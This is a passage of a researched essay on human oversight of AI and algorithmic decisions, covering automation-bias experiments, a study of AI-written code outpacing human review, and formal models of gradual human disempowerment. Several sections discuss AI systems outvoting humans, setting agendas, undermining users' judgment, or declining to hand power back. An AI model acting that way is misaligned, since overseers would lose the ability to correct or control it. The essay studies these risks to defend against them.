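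The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars. Europe's most detailed duty of human oversight therefore does not apply to military targeting. The limits of this exclusion are unclear. If border police use a drone-imaging program that the army also uses, their use can fall under the Act, but according to Verfassungsblog, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice.

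### Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that legal duties of human oversight can work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required.

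Much of the evidence suggested that human oversight works poorly. Police in London thought facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges readily overrode risk scores, but often to detain people the software had recommended releasing. Explanations of a system's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Green thinks part of the problem is that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

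Officials who override software can easily make decisions less accurate. Suppose software decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 right. If an official reverses ten of them at random, about nine of those ten will have been correct, so accuracy falls to about 82 per cent. Reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct mistakes, and only a tenth of the cases are mistakes. Some official guidance nonetheless treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives officials a reason to disagree for the sake of it.

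Green's second objection is that the promise of a human check makes bad systems acceptable and shifts blame to the staff who use them. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed the investigation and said the software had not failed, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use it in a largely Black city bore more responsibility than the detective who trusted it.

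Green proposes that agencies justify a system in two stages before they adopt it. First, the agency writes a report that explains why an algorithm suits the decision, how accurate and fair the algorithm is, and what experiments show about the people who will oversee it. The algorithm should have a smaller role when it is less trustworthy or when the decision depends more on individual circumstances. Researchers would test human oversight of the algorithm with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

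This procedure would have obliged the Dutch benefits office to disclose that its model scored people on nationality. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because the officials who misled Cabinet would have written the report. Legislators may also approve a system despite noticing its flaws, as Dutch members of parliament did with the benefits laws. Green's remedy moves the burden from overworked reviewers to bodies that are also short of time and information. It still helps that these bodies would make one decision before a system is adopted instead of thousands afterwards.

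### Replies to Green

One reply to Green is that he defines oversight too narrowly, as only a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that poor arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They propose at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual reports in real time, a developer watches for a decline in the model's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained. Their disagreement with Green is partly about words, because the second and third layers are close to what he calls institutional oversight.

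Green's evidence also includes a counterexample. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault temporarily caused it to show wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records. Like the officers who checked a false missile warning against radar data, they had evidence that did not come from the program.

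*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, tested the general point by pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. Green is therefore right about many prediction tasks. An overseer is more valuable when the file lacks information that a person can find, such as whether a building has become a school.

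A human check is valuable for more than accuracy, because it lets a refused applicant give reasons to a person, who can be persuaded by a circumstance nobody anticipated. Green would answer that this depends on the official having time and authority, and that a law requiring less gives the applicant only the appearance of a hearing.

### Do people trust machines more than experts?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Some saw a prediction from an algorithm and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

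It also tested "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this when the advice was negative about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, publicity can improve oversight, though it is not known how long the effect lasts.

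These results count against the idea that officials defer more to computers than to colleagues, but they don't establish that officials catch a computer's mistakes. An official who accepts bad advice equally readily from both shows no automation bias in this design, but would still be a poor overseer.

Some experts trust machines too little. In an experiment published in 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions less weight than their accuracy deserved. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average.

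In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

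If the pattern holds for officials, a half-day course could leave new overseers at the worst point on the curve. The experiment did not test this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse after assessing large numbers of aircraft.

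### Discrimination that one case does not reveal

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to the conditions of Article 14 in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Its researchers recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose job candidates or loan applicants with the help of an AI's recommendations. Some participants worked with an AI that discriminated by gender, and others with one programmed to be fair.

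The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced those choices. In later interviews, some said they put their company's interests before fairness, and participants wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The reviewers' failure is understandable, because discrimination may be invisible in any single case. Suppose software compares equally qualified men and women and recommends the woman 40 per cent of the time instead of 50. A manager who sees 20 pairs will find that it recommended about eight women where ten would be fair, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 2,000 pairs, it recommends about 800 women instead of 1,000, which chance cannot explain. An auditor with the totals could quickly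 detect the problem, but a manager who is attentive, well trained and free to override the software could still miss it while formally satisfying Article 14.

A resume-screening experiment in the United States produced a similar result. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI that imitated the racial preferences of real models. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates from all racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 per cent of the time.

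### Advice from language models

A language model can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument, which may hide the mistake from its overseer. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who received only correct advice.

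All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to judge an AI's output critically. The awareness that Article 14 calls for did not fully protect them from faulty advice. However, the trial was small and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave included that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first experiment, compared with working without AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects held for any mix of right and wrong answers, the assistant would raise average accuracy if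 it was right more than three-eighths of the time.

Relying on such an assistant is therefore often sensible, but it is a bad sign for oversight. An overseer has to catch the assistant's wrong answers, and on those people did worse than they would have done alone. Shaw and Nave added time pressure in one experiment, and payment and feedback in another. Both changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. Longer review times alone would probably not solve the problem.

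Small changes to the task also affect how well people check AI output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. The SweetREX instructions for reviewing regulations create a similar incentive to accept suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably in the experiment than those who welcomed it, so an agency might benefit from assigning some of the checking to sceptics.

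Overseers may also choose an ineffective method. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four small workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked how a language model had graded 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found that this did not work well and was frustrating. Others preferred to work out where the model was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure who caught more errors, so they suggest ways to improve oversight but do not show that these work.

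As models improve, overseers see fewer mistakes, and those that remain are likely to be harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### A company that doubled its code

Experiments last an hour or so and rarely show what happens when an organisation's output keeps growing. Software companies provide better evidence, because they record every change to their code and who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year.

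They did so in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 proposed changes a month to 44, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written. AI may not have caused all of the increase. The study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent, but two other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption below 20 per cent.

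The company's total number of changes tripled, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The table scales the monthly figures so that early 2025 equals 100 changes.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
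| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more code than before, but nine times as many changes went through with no human review. The share of changes with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment. This is the clearest evidence so far that growth can make human checking less thorough, and the results closely match the formula for review time.

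When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took 20 per cent longer to get through review. The problem was too few human reviewers, not simply growing trust in AI, and managers responded by sending more changes to AI reviewers and later by approving some automatically.

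Despite all this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A defender of automation can reasonably conclude that the company lost little when people stopped reading every change. Perhaps the old reviews had caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught the ones that people would have found.

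But a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, so the reversal rate does not reflect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify in three years. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but accept that they cannot rule out slower damage. The company could learn more by planting known faults in, say, 200 changes and counting how many the human and AI reviewers each caught. The comparison with government also has limits, because a developer can often undo a bad change in minutes.

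The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on what staff could spend on it. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code got such changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if many changes go unreviewed and the rest are reviewed thoroughly.

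*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the largest comparison, covering 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that had held steady since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. The depth of review fell much more. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64 per cent fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 54 per cent fewer on changes with no trace of AI, than they had written on all changes in early 2024. Some of the changes with no trace of AI may still have contained AI-written code, but if most did not, the growth in AI-written code has also reduced the attention that people give to each other's work.

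## Formal models of shrinking human decision power

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small acts of delegation, could happen without any AI system seizing power. By October 2026 CBS News had covered the argument for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The experiments on human oversight and the study of the company that doubled its code were too short to show where decades of delegation would lead. Researchers use formal models to try to work this out from assumptions.

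### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on income tax does better when its citizens have jobs, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to do it. This gives people some influence between elections, and even in countries without elections. If automation cut taxes on wages from 80 per cent of a government's revenue to 20 per cent, a general strike would threaten one-fifth of that revenue instead of four-fifths. Citizens would still have their votes, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

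Nobody has to intend this outcome. Each ministry that replaces its caseworkers with AI saves money, and each decision may be right when considered alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar losses in the economy and in culture, with each loss speeding up the others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of people and AI, so the early stages may not look like replacement. If the mixed teams win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while every team still includes a person.

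As a rough comparison, political scientists have long debated whether governments funded by oil become less accountable to their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive even when the state depends less on taxing its people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in history people have organised, fought over new technologies and sometimes changed course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a major social conflict before the technology arrives. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that opposition depends on the leverage that people stand to lose, since a strike works only if the employer needs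 the workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the early years of the process.

### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon, a mathematician, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, propose a way to track the loss of human decision power. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

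Moon and Boudreaux's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also name three ways AI can reduce human power. An institution can remove people from decision-making roles, give AI systems decision-making power of their own, or let AI shape which options reach the people who decide.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the members one by one.

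| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can win a vote without an AI only if they all agree. Once a third AI joins, people can't decide anything without at least one AI's vote.

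The count treats all members as independent, which AI systems may not be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, and could in effect make decisions that millions of people made before. Suppose the committee's two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, while the three people vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no. The AI pair loses only when all three people vote against it, so it wins seven votes out of eight, while each person is on the winning side in only five. This advantage comes from voting as a bloc, so two people who always voted together would have it too.

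Moon and Boudreaux hope to detect the point at which the loss of human decision power accelerates, but that point depends partly on the metric. The minimal coalitions have three members in every row of the table, so tracking their size would not reveal the loss. The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest at the start, from ten to four to one. The average number of people in a coalition falls steadily, by 0.6 with each replacement.

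Their model formally defines an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee could get there without any AI members, so counting them would not reveal the danger. If the committee dismissed two people and left their work to software controlled by the others, any two of the remaining three could decide. If it dismissed two more, one person would decide everything. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment describes this danger for a whole country, where an obedient bureaucracy run by AI lets leaders sidestep human checks and balances.

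A single minimal coalition can also be harmless. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous has only one, consisting of all twelve jurors, and each juror can block a verdict. The end state is alarming only when the coalition is small or consists of AI systems, so both the number of coalitions and their membership matter.

### When software sets the agenda

Boudreaux considers control of the agenda the subtlest of the three ways AI can reduce human power. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he calls it "practically invisible" because people never hear about the options the AI has excluded.

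Suppose the five members are all human again and have money for a clinic, a road or a flood barrier. They rank the projects as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Clinic | Road | Flood barrier |
| Two | Road | Flood barrier | Clinic |
| One | Flood barrier | Clinic | Road |

Three members prefer the clinic to the road, four prefer the road to the barrier, and three prefer the barrier to the clinic, so every project loses to one of the others. If software draws up a shortlist of two, the project it omits determines the winner, even though the software has no vote and all ten minimal coalitions are still human. The clinic wins if the barrier is omitted, the road wins if the clinic is omitted, and the barrier wins if the road is omitted.

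Committee chairs and the civil servants who write shortlists had this power long before AI. It is also limited, because if three members put the clinic first, the software could defeat it only by leaving it out. Somebody would ask why it was missing from a list of three projects, but probably not from a list of 400. Software that proposes targets, as Maven does, or sorts consultation responses into themes has some of the same influence.

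The model can represent this influence by counting the software as a member whose consent every proposal needs. A project then needs the software and any three people. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now has four members, including the software, which can block any project but cannot approve one alone. If any committee member may add a project from the full list, the software loses that veto and the original ten coalitions return. A right to add options therefore protects human power, whereas a right to reject the software's suggestions leaves its veto in place.

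An AI can narrow people's choices just by making suggestions. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates a person choosing among actions while an AI nudges them slightly towards the one it has calculated to be best. Over time, the person has fewer options left. The options survive when the simulation sets a hard limit on how far an option's value can fall. The simulation assumes that the AI's suggestions also change what the actions are worth, so it shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

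### Advice and unused vetoes

Formally, an AI adviser belongs to no decisive coalition, because the official can ignore it. Boudreaux is more interested in AI systems that "effectively become members of the deciding groups". That idea resembles the European court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, where a credit score counted as the decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough. But reliance alone is little evidence of lost human control. *Who's in Charge?* notes that deferring to an AI is not inherently a problem.

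Planting errors in some of the software's recommendations could help show whether it is advising an official or in practice deciding. Suppose one official accepts 95 per cent of sound recommendations and 90 per cent of faulty ones. The software is in practice deciding, because the official's answer hardly depends on whether the recommendation is sound. If a second official also accepts 95 per cent of the sound recommendations but only 10 per cent of the faulty ones, the software is acting as an adviser.

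The two officials' everyday records would look almost the same. If the software is wrong once in a hundred cases, the first official overrides about 5 per cent of its recommendations and the second about 6 per cent. Boudreaux suggests three warning signs: the override rate, the time people have to decide, and the range of tasks an AI handles. The last two are probably better signs than the override rate.

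A veto raises a similar problem, because people can have one for years without using it. An unused veto is evidence of control only if its holder would notice when to use it. In 1996 the US Congress gave itself a fast procedure for cancelling agency rules. It cancelled one rule in the next 20 years, then 16 in 2017 and 2018. Congress had the power throughout, and agencies that expected a hostile vote could drop a rule before Congress saw it. Software doesn't adjust to a veto in this way unless its developers feed the rejections back into it. If they do, it may also learn which weak proposals a hurried reviewer lets through.

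Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military operations and democratic governance. A rule that every minimal coalition must include a person would allow two AI members on the five-member committee, but not three. The rule is easy to check and would stop AI systems from outvoting all the human members. But two AI members could still pass a measure with one person who habitually votes with them, and the committee would be following the rule.

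### Measuring a ministry

The coalition metrics fit a committee better than a ministry. In a hypothetical ministry that gives grants for flood defences, software scores 400 applications and shortlists 60, a panel of officials picks 20, and the minister signs the list but may legally change it in any way. Under the legal rules, the minister alone is the only minimal coalition for every grant. The ministry had therefore reached the model's end state in its own small field before it bought any software.

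Researchers could avoid this odd result by including the courts, parliament and voters, who can overrule or remove the minister. They would then learn about the state as a whole but little about flood grants. They could instead estimate who decides in practice, which requires experiments as well as an organisation chart.

The ministry could, for example, add 20 randomly chosen rejected applications to the shortlist without telling the panel which they are. The panel would then pick 20 of 80 applications, or one in four. If it picks five of the 20 rejected ones, it is choosing them at the same rate as the rest, which means the software has been rejecting applications that the panel would have picked. If it picks none, the software has saved the officials a lot of reading and taken little power from them. The test takes little extra work, but it measures only agreement with the panel, so it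 would not reveal a bias that the panel and the software share.

Existing measurements mostly concern individuals. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find how often Claude undermined users' own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for such harm appears to be increasing. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency. An assistant could do well on both measures even if a ministry that uses it dismisses its reviewers.

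Military institutions have the same gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and that the concept still needs a clear formal definition. RAND's coalitions could provide one, and Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" of new AI models. But a model's effect depends heavily on where an institution uses it, so an audit of the model alone would have missed both the shortlist and the minister's signature.

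### Delegation and the power to take it back

The main objection to these models is that democracies have always delegated decisions and remained democracies, so a legislature that delegates to software is doing nothing new. Legislatures leave drug approvals to medicines regulators and interest rates to central banks because specialists do the work better. Britain's Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998 but let the Treasury override it in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury has never used this power, yet few people would say that Parliament has lost control of the Bank, since it can repeal the law. A count of decisive coalitions would show the transfer as a loss for elected politicians, although they chose it and can reverse it.

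*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* replies that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, and other elected bodies can restrain one, whereas AI agents may face much less democratic oversight and it may be harder to find out why they acted. This fits an AI that acts for a private company, but it is weaker for a government system, because voters can remove the minister who bought it. The Carnegie analysis suggests a better reply for that case. Delegating to human agencies spreads power a little because their staff can object, leak a document or refuse an order, which an obedient machine would not do.

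The stronger reply concerns reversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Boudreaux gives three reasons this could happen: the AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might lack the skills to take over, and it might cost too much to remove AI from everything that depends on it. The first applies only when disempowerment is nearly complete. The other two could matter much earlier, and the third is close to Weizenbaum's warning about computers that nobody can remove without wrecking the institution that relies on them.

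There is some evidence for lost skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. They found that after about ten minutes of AI help, people performed worse and gave up more often when they had to work without it. The trials don't show whether the effect lasts or whether it would occur in an experienced tax inspector, but officials who use AI every day would use it for far longer than ten minutes.

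An institution can also lose skills without noticing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI's plausible output hides the decline of the staff and knowledge behind it. The paper accepts that AI can complement human work in well-governed settings, so its warning is mainly about replacing staff.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how a community could lose its shared knowledge. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which everybody shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a caseworker who investigates an odd claim learns about one family, but may also discover a flaw in the rule and add to general knowledge by telling colleagues. If AI supplies the answer about the family, the caseworker has less reason to investigate, and the office never learns about the flaw. According to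 an MIT summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good because people stop learning. Below a critical level, the shared stock of knowledge no longer sustains itself. A real office might avoid this if the AI reported the flaw, or if managers paid people to keep investigating.

Sahoo (2026) makes the boldest forecast, in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In Sahoo's simulation, governments with AGI keep responding to visible crises, move their experts away from long-term work, and come to treat human judgment as a burden. People still vote, but after 15 to 20 years the institutions' human capacity falls too low to recover. Standard safeguards, such as ways to contest decisions,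 only delay this to 25 to 35 years. No government has yet gone through such a collapse, so nobody can check the equations against a real case. Jedlička's criticism that resistance is missing also applies here.

Reversibility is easier to test than to forecast, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month with software and has kept six caseworkers, each able to decide 400 a month by hand. If Parliament ordered the office to switch the software off, the six would decide 2,400 claims a month and leave 7,600 undecided. If hiring and training more staff took a year, about 91,000 claims would be waiting by the end. Parliament would still have the legal power to give the order, but few members would vote for it because of the backlog.

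The office could instead buy different software, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude with rival models. That would end its dependence on one supplier but wouldn't return any decisions to people. To be able to return them at once, the office would need 25 caseworkers, 19 more than it has now. While the software is in use, they could decide a random sample of claims by hand, which would keep up their skills and measure the software's error rate. Sahoo recommends deliberate inefficiency of this kind, including protected budgets for long-term work and some decisions that only people may make. This is politically difficult because the office would have to pay the 19 extra salaries every year but would benefit only if someone had to switch the software off.
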